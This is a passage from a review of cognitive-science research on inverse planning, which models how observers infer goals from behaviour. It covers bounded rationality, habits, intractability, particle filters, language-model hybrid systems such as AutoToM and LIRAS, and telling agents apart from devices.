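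Eight raters is a small sample, but the researchers also checked the method against people's actual goals. Five people solved puzzles of this kind. When they were three-quarters of the way through, the method ranked their true goal first in 79 per cent of the mazes and 73 per cent of the puzzles about spelling words with blocks. For actors simulated with the model's own settings, the figures were 73 per cent for the mazes and 87 per cent for the spelling puzzles. The planner therefore works fairly well for real people, even though nobody fitted it to how they plan.

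The softmax rule is still useful in models with limited search. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' later model of guessing words from lettered blocks, the actor improves its estimates by a limited search and then uses the softmax rule to choose among actions.

### Mistaken goals and slips of the hand

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two kinds of error to a model of limited planning. An actor may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with blocks builds "paer". It may also do something it did not plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. Observers can often tell the kinds of error apart by how long they last. A man who turns back for his keys one step out of the house probably made a slip, but if he gets as far as the bus stop, he probably failed to plan.

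Alanqary and colleagues tested the model on the gem maze and on word-building. They analysed judgements from 18 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second, and the full model's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.87 and 0.86. In one maze, the actor used up its key on the first of two doors to the red gem. Participants recognised at once that the actor wanted the red gem, although they could see that the gem was now out of reach. The softmax model's predictions shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the actor could reach without a key. When the blocks spelled "paer", participants chose "pear", while the softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which needed fewer moves from there.

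Softmax noise alone fitted slightly better than the full model when the actor made simple slips in the maze. It also did well on short-sighted plans in word-building, possibly because the actor could correct those mistakes in one or two moves. The researchers designed the sequences to contain the kinds of error in their model, so the experiments don't show what other kinds people recognise.

The researchers also asked participants whether the actor had made a mistake in the last two sequences they saw. Nobody reported a mistake when there wasn't one, and most people noticed real mistakes (81 per cent in the maze and 70 per cent in word-building). But participants correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time. People can apparently infer the right goal from an attempt that contains a mistake without being able to say what went wrong.

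### Habits

The actors in these models still plan, even if badly, but much everyday behaviour is habitual. In a habit, past rewards have strengthened a response, and the actor repeats it without working out the consequences. Psychologists have shown this in rats that learn to press a lever for food. If the experimenters then pair the food with illness, moderately trained rats stop pressing, but extensively trained rats continue.

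In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) asked whether observers expect habitual behaviour in the circumstances that actually produce it. They described a man starting a new job who is warned that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants also learned how his door knobs at home work and whether he hesitated. They predicted which way he would turn the office knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The table gives the average predictions of 41 people.

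| Door knobs at home | He turns the knob at once | He hesitates first |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 85 | 84 |
| Counter-clockwise | 33 | 64 |

A rational planner who had heard the warning would turn the knob clockwise in all four cases. Participants instead expected a man with the wrong habit to jam the door if he was in a hurry. In a separate experiment, they thought he was more likely to make the mistake if he had a lot on his mind. Haste and mental load do make people's behaviour more habitual, so observers seem to know roughly when people will act out of habit.

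Habits also affected blame. When participants read that the man had jammed the door and trapped a colleague in the office all day, they rated his blame at 48 out of 100 if he was used to turning knobs that way and 69 if he wasn't.

One way to add habits to inverse planning would be to mix two planners:

P(action) = h × P(action | habit) + (1 − h) × P(action | plan)

Here h is the chance that a habit controls the behaviour, and it would rise with repetition, haste and distraction. Gershman and colleagues tested the direction of these effects, which is a weaker test than fitting a formula to the size of people's judgements.

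### Overlooking things

An actor can also plan well from an incomplete picture of its surroundings. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who first choose which objects to pay attention to and then plan as if nothing else existed:

P(set of objects) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects + bias)

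The value is what the plan would actually achieve, so a driver usually attends to whatever could cause a crash and ignores a car parked across the street. The bias represents learned tendencies. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may not think to look for ice. In a simple simulation, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one icy patch but avoids another. With a strong bias, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

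Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether a model with unlimited attention could reproduce such driving. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, and fitted a standard model to them by adjusting its noise, its discounting and an extra reward for driving on ice. None of the combinations they tried reproduced the driver's behaviour. The best fit was more erratic than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. It also mostly crossed only the first of two icy patches, whereas the driver had crossed the two about equally often.

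An observer who ignores what an actor notices can also infer the wrong preference. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes a maze in which an actor can reach one of two goals only by using notches. If the actor does not notice the notches, it goes to the other goal. A model that estimates only rewards may infer that the actor prefers that goal, even if the actor prefers the one it thinks it can't reach.

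Some biases are easier to detect than others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips. They succeeded for traffic cones and ice but did worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver attends to it, whatever their bias, so the bias rarely affects their driving. The researchers also recovered biases from 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. So far they have tested the method only on simulated drivers whose rewards they already knew, and human drivers' biases will be harder to recover.

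The task also affects whether a limitation is visible. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated actors who clicked on a branching tree to reveal rewards, paying for each click, before choosing a path. The actors looked one, two or three steps ahead and could remember either two or five of the rewards they had found. On trees two levels deep, their behaviour revealed essentially nothing about either limit. On trees five levels deep, Bayesian inference identified the right one of the six combinations 88 per cent of the time. Shallower trees usually gave more information per click, however, so the best task depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Although the actors were simulated, the result suggests that an observer may know somebody for years and still have no idea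 how far ahead they plan, because most daily tasks don't require planning far ahead.

### Observers who take short cuts

While all these models limit the actor, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, limited the observer. In their example, a robot has to collect three parts to make a key for either a green door or an orange one. There are several copies of each part, so the robot can make either key in many ways. Its path so far looks like a start on the orange key, but careful checking shows that other copies would have given it a shorter route to that key. A full inverse planning model therefore infers that the robot's goal is the green door. People often say orange, because they don't check every combination.

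Nakahashi and Yamada's model gives more weight to plans that are easy to predict from the actions so far. It judges this by the length of the route needed to complete each plan. They tested it on 47 adults in Japan, who saw nine unfinished paths and rated four possible products for each. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for full inverse planning. Unlike the new model, full inverse planning did worse when the actor had more types of part left to collect, and so more possible ways to continue.

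The researchers designed the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree, which makes the gap look larger than it would in everyday situations. Most participants fitted the new model better, but some fitted full inverse planning better and seem to have worked through the alternatives. When inverse planning fails, then, the fault may not lie in its picture of the actor. Even with a perfect forward planner, the model would go wrong where observers don't consider all the plans it includes.

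### Do observers expect too much rationality?

Some evidence suggests that they do. In another of Gershman and colleagues' experiments, 264 people watched a commuter take the shortest route home either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened. After two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the commuter would take it, and after eight, 86 per cent did. Gershman and colleagues consider this too confident, because in an earlier study of people navigating a virtual maze, most participants missed half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

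Observers also seem slow to consider habits unprompted. The researchers told 51 people that a commuter might have formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5 to 100 days on the old route. The more days he had commuted, the more likely participants thought he was to stick to the old route, although the predicted chance levelled off at about half. When the researchers asked 33 others without mentioning habits, the number of days made no significant difference.

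Betting on real people's goals gives similar results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions. In each market, a user asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability of a yes. The final price averaged 49.4 per cent, but only 45.0 per cent of the markets ended in a yes. For questions about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. Prices were too high even when the person asking never traded, but not when the question was about something they would not want, such as a relapse.

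One would expect this if observers assume that people will carry out their plans. But the bettors may also have wished the person well, or known too little about their past record. Also, 95 per cent of these markets opened at the default price of 50 per cent and the average then hardly moved, so some of the gap may exist only because few people traded.

Other findings suggest the opposite. In the door-knob experiments, observers expected mistakes from someone who had just heard how to avoid them. Participants in the gem maze inferred goals from plans that had already failed. In earlier laboratory studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people predicted later completion times for someone else's task than that person did, and drew more on past experience. People also predict others' generosity fairly accurately but overestimate their own.

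It is also hard to tell whether observers assume too much rationality. Gershman and colleagues point out that they don't know how often real commuters would miss the shortcut, so they can't establish that observers attribute habits too rarely. Most likely, observers start by assuming that people plan, and consider habit, distraction or temptation when something in the situation suggests it. A door knob suggests such an explanation, but a street map apparently doesn't. If so, no single value of β can describe how rational observers expect people to be.

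### Preference or error

Each new kind of error gives an observer another way to explain the same action, and watching for longer may not settle which explanation is right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A woman who eats doughnuts every day may love them and choose perfectly, or she may hate them and always do the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her can't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The explanation that she wants whatever she does is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving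 it, that a sensible account of a person's preferences and biases would be considerably longer. Yet people often agree about who has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Participants' explanations of doughnuts and jammed doors suggest two such assumptions, that people generally try to get what they want and that they fail in familiar ways when circumstances make failure likely. Not everyone shares the same assumptions, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

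## Where the candidate explanations come from and how they are computed

Assumptions about how people fail can help an observer choose between explanations, but the observer first needs some explanations. In most experiments so far, the researchers supplied them, along with the possible actions and their costs. This setup leaves out two problems that people face in open situations: forming a hypothesis space, the set of explanations worth considering, and searching it even when it is too large to check in full.

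### Why the full calculation is intractable

Suppose an observer considers 30 simple desires, and a person might have any number of them at once. That makes 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. If each desire affected behaviour separately, the observer could judge them one at a time. But when desires interact, an action may make sense only under particular combinations. Finding a combination that explains everything the person did can then be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most specialists doubt, any method that solves every case of such a problem needs time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

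Mark Blokpoel, Iris van Rooij and colleagues raised this difficulty for inverse planning in 2013. They asked how people could infer goals so quickly if the Bayesian account were true. Their answer was that everyday situations must satisfy constraints that make the calculation easy, and that a theory of goal inference should state them. One restriction that helps is a small number of candidates. If people have at most two of the 30 desires at once, only 466 combinations remain. An observer can check them all, provided that working out what someone would do under each one is also cheap. If both conditions hold, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculate that the total effort is at most proportional to

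number of goals × planning effort per step × number of steps

Blokpoel and colleagues warn that the number of possible goals may grow exponentially with another quantity. For example, a person with 9 to 11 lettered blocks could be trying to spell any of 150 to 800 English words.

Van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham argued in 2011 that assuming people only approximate the answer doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In some cases, the actions have a probability slightly above zero if some combination of desires could have produced them, and exactly zero otherwise. A method that always came within a factor of two of the right probability would tell these two possibilities apart, and would therefore solve the original puzzle. Approximation does work in many particular cases, for instance when a few explanations hold most of the probability and are easy to find, but the theory then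 needs to specify the features that make those cases easy.

Modellers usually reply that inverse planning is a computational-level theory in Marr's sense, so it doesn't specify the procedure people use. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), which models inferences from a single snapshot of a scene, explicitly distinguishes this kind of theory from an account of the procedure. It classes an earlier account of such inferences as computational-level, and proposes tracking people's eye movements to test whether they use an algorithm like its own.

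The reply addresses the objection that nobody could check a billion combinations one by one. It doesn't fully answer the complexity results, which show that no procedure can reach the same conclusions quickly in every case. So either people depart from Bayes' rule when the problem is hard, or the theory holds only for a limited range of situations.

### Following a few plans at a time

Many recent models approximate the calculation with a particle filter, which keeps a small set of specific guesses, called particles, and adjusts their weights as evidence arrives. Sequential inverse plan search, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 method for actors who plan only a few steps ahead, uses particles that each combine a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The approximation avoids having to add up the probabilities of every plan the actor might have had in mind, as an exact calculation would.

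This example uses the gem maze with invented numbers and six particles, two each for the red, yellow and blue gems. The particles start with equal weights, and the program runs a short search to give each one the first few steps of a plan. The search is partly random, so two particles with the same goal can have different plans. The actor then steps left. Both blue plans and one yellow plan began with that step, and the other three plans began with a step to the right. The model allows for some error in what the observer sees, so it multiplies the weights of the plans that fit by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1. The blue gem now has a probability of 0.60 of being the goal, the yellow 0.33 and the red 0.07.

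When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of six from the old one, in proportion to the weights. This tends to duplicate good guesses and remove poor ones, which concentrates computation where it is useful. But it can also eliminate the right answer, for instance if the actor wanted the red gem all along and had only gone to fetch a key. The program therefore occasionally tries out replacements, which are either goals close to the actor's latest position or new plans that begin around the point where an old plan and the actual path diverged. A statistical rule for accepting or rejecting replacements keeps the program's method of choosing them from biasing the result.

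The method is fast largely because it assumes that the actor plans only a little way ahead, so the observer need not plan any further. The program extends a particle's plan only when the plan runs out or the actor does something that the plan did not cover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that the method often took orders of magnitude less computation than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning.

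The complexity results still apply to particle filters. Adding particles can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to the exact answer, but a hard case may require an enormous number of them. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* leaves open how quickly its sampling method converges as problems grow.

### Simpler models and shorter observation

An observer can also save effort by using a simpler model of the actor. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, instead of searching for the best one. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, applied this idea to BToM. They recorded people steering a figure through six mazes. Some participants saw the whole maze and a single exit, some saw four exits but could not tell which was theirs until it came into view, and others were unsure of the route. Pöppel and Kopp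 built a specialised model for each kind of uncertainty and a full model that tracked all the possible mental states at once. They also tested a method that uses one simple model and switches to another when the first no longer predicts well enough. Switching took less computation than the full model and predicted people's moves better. The main aim was to help artificial assistants understand their users, and the models were compared with what the actors did, so the results show that switching is efficient but not that human observers do it.

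Another way to save effort is to watch for less time. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a version of the treasure hunt described earlier, in which one of several wizards holds an amulet the player may need. Moving one step cost 3 points, questioning a wizard cost 5, and watching another player take a step cost 1. Unspent points counted towards a cash bonus.

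The model compares the cost of exploring alone with the expected cost of watching first:

expected cost of watching = sum over hypotheses of P(hypothesis) × (points spent watching + cost of exploring afterwards)

Each hypothesis combines a goal and a belief that the other player might have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player would lose 40 points by exploring alone and one point for each step spent watching the other player. If the other player needs the same amulet, 6 steps of watching will reveal who has it and reduce the loss from exploring to 25, for a total of 31. If not, the player will discover after 3 steps that watching is useless and still lose 40 points by exploring, for a total of 43. When the two cases are equally likely, the average loss from watching first is 37 points, so watching is worthwhile. If the chance that the other player needs the amulet is only 0.2, the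 average rises to 40.6, and setting off at once is slightly better.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the number of steps people watched. When there were two other players, it gives a separate correlation for each.

| Other players and treasures | Participants | Full model | No inference of goals or beliefs | No weighing of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one treasure | 53 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
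| One expert, three treasures | 94 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Two experts, three treasures | 78 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.27 |
| Expert and novice, three treasures | 73 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.23 |

Unlike most of the models described so far, this one had no parameters fitted to people's behaviour. The researchers set β at 0.5 in advance and used the same costs that participants faced. The model treats the amulet's location as settled once its probability passes 0.95, and ignores hypotheses below 0.1. These values were the same in all four experiments, so tuning can't explain the high correlations.

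In the fourth experiment, the novice didn't know which wizard had the amulet and tried the nearest one first. When there were few wizards and the novice was close to one, people preferred to watch the novice, whose next move would reveal whether that wizard had the amulet. With many wizards, that move would rule out only one of them, and people watched the expert instead. A fixed rule of learning from experts would not predict this reversal.

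However, the model consistently predicted less watching than people did. Its estimate for exploring alone includes the cost of visiting every remaining wizard, even though a player can stop after finding the amulet. This should make the model predict too much watching, which makes the gap more surprising. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may be curious, or may want more evidence than the best strategy requires.

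The study shows that people weigh the drawbacks of watching against those of exploring, but it doesn't measure the mental effort of working out what someone wants. The model also does nothing to reduce that effort. It has one particle for every combination of goal and belief, and the researchers computed its inferences in advance.

### Thinking of possible goals

All these methods start from a list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used no such list. They showed 100 people in the United States an actor stacking lettered blocks and asked which English word, of three to eight letters, the actor was spelling. Participants could type as many guesses as they liked and withdraw them later. Each participant saw 8 of the 16 scenarios.

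The researchers explain this by proposing that people know which parts of a goal tend to go together. Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle thinks of tea, and someone who sees the letters INK thinks of "pink" or "drink". Their model completes partial words using the statistics of which letters follow which, much as a phone does, and then checks each suggestion by inverse planning. Suppose the actor puts I on top of NK, which suggests "pink", and then puts T on top of P. Completion alone would still suggest "pink", because the partial word is still INK. Inverse planning makes "pink" much less likely, because an actor who wanted to spell it would have no reason to cover the P.

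After each action, the model generates a few new words and gives each one a weight:

weight ∝ P(word) × P(actions | word) / P(completion suggests word)

The division corrects for how easily a word comes to mind. If completion suggests one word five times as often as another that is equally plausible, each copy of the first gets a fifth of the weight of each copy of the second, so over many samples the two words get equal total weight. With only a few samples, the second word may never come up. Sampling two new words after each of ten actions gives at most 20 words to consider, whereas the exact calculation must consider every word the blocks can spell, between 145 and 807 words.

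The researchers measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of particles, and was closest to people with only two. The exact model scored 0.31, and completion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the exact model may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers chose its parameters to bring the combined model closer to people.

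People's mistakes are better evidence. In some scenarios, the first moves suggested a word but only served to reach other blocks. Participants and the combined model both held on to wrong guesses such as "atom" and "custom". In other scenarios, planning ruled out an obvious completion, as with "pink", and participants and the combined model did much better than completion alone. People therefore seem to check the goals that come to mind against the actor's behaviour, but only a few at a time.

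Candidate goals are unusually easy to generate for spelling, because a dictionary lists every possible goal and letter statistics show which ones are likely given a fragment. No such list exists of reasons why someone might be crouching behind a tree. Language models are trained on a great deal of what people write about one another, so several groups now use them to generate possible explanations.

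### Letting a language model write the model

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* applies inverse planning to short texts about an obstacle course with trophies behind locked doors. A language model, GPT-3.5, translates each sentence into code. Descriptions of the course become conditions on possible maps, statements about keys become rules, and reports of the player's actions become observations. NIPE then generates maps that meet the conditions and runs inverse planning on them. In one text, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, the bronze one is behind a red door, and keys open only doors of a different colour. Alice picks up a red key, which can't open the red door, so she is probably not after the bronze. In an experiment with 18 texts and 46 participants, NIPE predicted people's ratings better than language models that answered directly. GPT-4, the largest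 of these, did moderately well on the simpler texts.

NIPE's language model translates rules that the text spells out. LIRAS, the system Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, takes pictures as well as text and leaves more of the modelling to the AI model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which handles both kinds of input, writes the rules of the environment, reads each picture square by square, and specifies which goals, beliefs, rewards and costs the actor might have. A Bayesian program then does the inference. The researchers tested LIRAS on the food trucks, on the maps with two kinds of terrain and packages to collect, and on new versions of the gem maze. The table gives correlations with people's average ratings.

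| Judgement | LIRAS | Same written model, but Gemini answers | OpenAI's o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Terrain: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Terrain: difficulty of walking | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gem mazes, one player (four versions) | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.11 to 0.57 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| Gem mazes, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

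The middle column is the most useful comparison. Gemini wrote the same kind of description in both cases, but its own answers barely correlated with people's on the first two tasks, so the Bayesian program was essential to matching people's answers there. LIRAS also predicted beliefs about the food trucks roughly as well as the version of BToM that Baker and colleagues built by hand (0.78), though it did worse on desires (0.75 against 0.91).

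Both people and LIRAS changed their inferences when the rules changed. In one gem maze, people thought the player wanted gem B. When they learned that keys could be reused, they judged gems A and B about equally likely, because the key ahead of the player could now open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS made the same change, while o3 and the other language models favoured only B. However, the researchers had given LIRAS a tutorial and a worked example, and had told every system which actions were available and how big the grid was, which people often work out for themselves.

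### One question, step by step

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model for still more of the process. The model selects which mental states to include, generates possible values for them and estimates the probabilities that link them. One test question is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages the roses without her knowledge, and she then starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

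AutoToM starts with a minimal model that contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It isn't clear from the story whether she has seen the damage, so the probability that she thinks the roses are fresh comes out at 0.50. The system then scores the model:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − 0.02 × number of unobserved variables

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for an even split between two. With two unobserved variables, the first model scores −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds Kavya's action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. She would be unlikely to use roses that she thought were damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, and AutoToM gives that answer. If the score had stayed below the threshold, AutoToM would have added earlier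 events from the story.

For the probability that Kavya thinks the roses are fresh to rise from 0.50 to 0.97, she has to be about 32 times as likely to use them if she thinks they are fresh as if she thinks they are damaged. In BToM, a planner would calculate this ratio from costs and rewards, but in AutoToM it comes from the language model's estimates. The score is also higher when the system is more certain, whether or not the answer is right. On a question with two options and three unobserved variables, the system accepts any answer it gives a probability of about 0.67 or more, so a confident mistake would end the search.

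Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as the language model. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same language model to test a later hybrid, PIP-ToM, on three of those sets. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions about | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | PIP-ToM |
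|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved in short stories (ToMi) | 77.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Everyday stories such as Kavya's (BigToM) | 82.4 | 86.9 | – |
| A person searching a flat (MMToM-QA) | 44.0 | 75.5 | 95.0 |
| People helping or hindering each other (MuMA-ToM) | 63.6 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| Beliefs about others' beliefs (Hi-ToM, subset) | 50.0 | 72.5 | 95.0 |

The gain is smallest on everyday stories and largest where the system has to follow a long series of actions. The extra computation can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o alone correctly answered all the ToMi questions about where an object really was, compared with 93 per cent for AutoToM. AutoToM made about 30 calls to the language model per question.

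GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and o3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these comparisons can't show whether a current model still benefits from the Bayesian part. The LIRAS results give some reason to doubt that it does, because o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did far better than GPT-4o on most of the tasks and matched LIRAS on several. However, o3 remained well behind LIRAS on both questions about the food trucks.

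### A small language for describing minds

AutoToM builds a new model for every question, which leaves open what those models have in common. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue that cognitive scientists have modelled how people reason about particular situations, but not the theory of mind people bring to all of them. The program for the food-truck study, for example, mixes rules for updating beliefs with rules about walls and parking spots. Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is like a small programming language, and that thinking about a situation is like writing a program in it.

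Their example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists already use to build models, including Chen and colleagues' model of relationships. Its basic words include "chooses", "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "observes". Programmers can put one person's thoughts inside another's, as in a program where Zoe thinks about how Ali chooses a bar. Such programs can describe any number of people and any depth of reasoning about one another. A single general-purpose formalism could do this too, but planning in the broadest one is at least as hard as any problem in NP. With memo, the programmer includes only what is needed to model the situation.

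According to Chandra and colleagues, the theory lies in the restrictions that the memo language places on programs. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali, who will go to one of two bars, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Meeting him is worth 10 units to her, and she chooses by the softmax rule with β at 1. She will nearly always go to the more likely bar, and they will meet about 69 per cent of the time. In a general probabilistic language, a programmer can easily write a program that rewards Zoe for being wherever Ali actually is. That program gives a probability above 0.999 that they meet, as if she knew where he was. memo rejects it, because Zoe can't base a choice on something she doesn't know. A version of memo without "thinks" could represent a three-year-old who doesn't yet understand false beliefs.

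Because memo contains no facts about bars or food trucks, something else must select the relevant facts from everything a person knows. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. As a demonstration, Chandra and colleagues gave the memo manual to a language model, DeepSeek v4, and told it about Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, and buys a plane ticket. They asked the model whether Travis thinks Rachel studies at Irvine.

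The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and rated each combination. It rated flying to Berkeley 5 and flying to Irvine, which is close to San Diego, −2. It then wrote a memo program to infer the campus from the ticket. With β at 1, the ratings imply a probability of 0.27 for Berkeley and 0.0006 for Irvine. If the model had rated flying to Irvine 2, the probability of Irvine would have been nearly fifty times higher, though still only 0.03. The Bayesian step is a few lines of arithmetic, and nearly everything that makes the answer sensible, including the geography and the idea that nobody flies such a short distance, comes from the ratings.

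### Do the hybrids test the theory?

Whether a system's success supports inverse planning as a psychological theory depends on which probabilities the language model supplies. In NIPE, LIRAS and the memo demonstration, the language model describes the situation, and a separate program works out what a roughly rational actor would do. If the predictions match people's judgements, this is some evidence for the assumption of rationality, as it was in the maze experiments. In AutoToM, the language model also estimates how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. Inverse planning is largely a theory of that probability, so AutoToM keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the theory's most distinctive claim with estimates from a system trained on human writing. AutoToM is also tested on questions with correct answers, whereas a psychological theory has to predict what people say, including when they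 are wrong or unsure.

Language models vary in how well they estimate these probabilities. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used the same Bayesian updates with language models of different sizes on the questions about a person searching a flat. Accuracy rose from 65.2 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 69.4 per cent with 405 billion, and reached 81.3 per cent when smaller models trained on similar scenes guided the large one. Since the Bayesian updates did not change, the improvement must have come from better estimates of what people do.

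Some of the difficulty, though, lies in keeping one person's information apart from another's, which is central to BToM. Liao and colleagues changed stories so that an object moved while a character wasn't looking. Without the separate record of what each character had witnessed, their system always gave the object's location correctly, but it was right about the character's belief only 22 per cent of the time. With the record, this rose to 99 per cent. The researchers had to build this separation into the system because the language model's knowledge of the world did not provide it.

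None of these hybrids has been used to test where people's own hypotheses come from. To do that, researchers would need to ask people which goals and alternatives occur to them and compare their answers with the language model's suggestions. The block-spelling study did this on a small scale, since its participants typed their own guesses and the model's suggestions came from letter statistics that the researchers could inspect.

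## Deciding whether an agent was involved at all

In most of the experiments so far, participants knew they were watching an agent. In everyday life, people often have to work out whether there is an agent before they can infer a goal. For example, a rustle in a hedge may come from a cat or from the wind, which has no goal.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

In 2009, Baker and colleagues suggested adding a second level to inverse planning. The lower level finds particular explanations for a movement, such as a goal. The upper level chooses between kinds of explanation: an intentional agent, an inanimate object, or a living thing that isn't acting on an intention. For an agent, the calculation is

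P(agent | movement) ∝ P(agent) × sum over goals of P(goal | agent) × P(movement | goal)

The other kinds of explanation have the same form, with physical forces or reflexes in place of goals. The most probable kind is the one that best predicts the movement, after weighting by prior probability. As with subgoals in the mazes, inventing a goal for every possible movement doesn't guarantee that a goal will be the most probable explanation, because all the goals must divide a fixed amount of prior probability among them.

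The comparison is easier to follow in bits. Recording an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so each bit an explanation saves doubles its odds. Suppose a dot makes 20 moves on a grid, each up, down, left or right. With no model to favour any direction, each move takes 2 bits to record and the whole path takes 40.

Now suppose the observer thinks the dot is heading for one of 64 equally likely places. Naming the goal costs 6 bits. A forward planner then predicts each move and is right 90 per cent of the time, with the remaining 10 per cent divided equally among the other three moves. A correct prediction costs 0.15 bits and an error costs 4.9. If the dot departs from the plan twice, the total is

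6 for the goal + 2.7 for 18 correct predictions + 9.8 for two errors = about 18.5 bits

This saves about 21.5 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by nearly 3 million if we ignore the bits needed to describe the planner. If describing the planner takes 500 bits, the agent explanation needs far more bits than it saves on a single path. But the observer has to describe the planner only once, so after 24 such paths the total saving exceeds 500 bits. Adults have used their model of planning on other people for years, which may be why a few seconds of movement can be enough for them to infer an agent.

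The example assumes that the observer knows the grid's layout and how often the dot makes mistakes, and that there is always a single best move. If two moves were equally good, encoding either one would take 1.15 bits instead of 0.15. The 500 bits is an invented figure, and the real one would depend on the description language.

The comparison favours an agent most when the only alternative is pure chance. Suppose instead that the alternative is a rule that the dot repeats its last move three-quarters of the time, as a drifting object might. A path that changes direction five times takes about 26 bits to describe under this rule. If stating the rule takes 20 bits, the planner gives a shorter total description only after 67 paths.

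### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tested this kind of comparison using a stronger alternative than chance. They call a system a device when it is described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when it is described by what it is trying to achieve. In their grid world, a device reacts only to its last move and whatever is in the next square, but this still allows about 280 trillion possible sets of rules. An agent heads for one of four coloured balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. They give the two kinds of explanation equal starting probability and average each over all its versions.

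The researchers made up paths to test the method. The table gives the cost of describing each path, converted to bits.

| Behaviour | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | below 0.01 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | above 0.99 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | above 0.99 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 | above 0.99 |
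| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | 0.08 |

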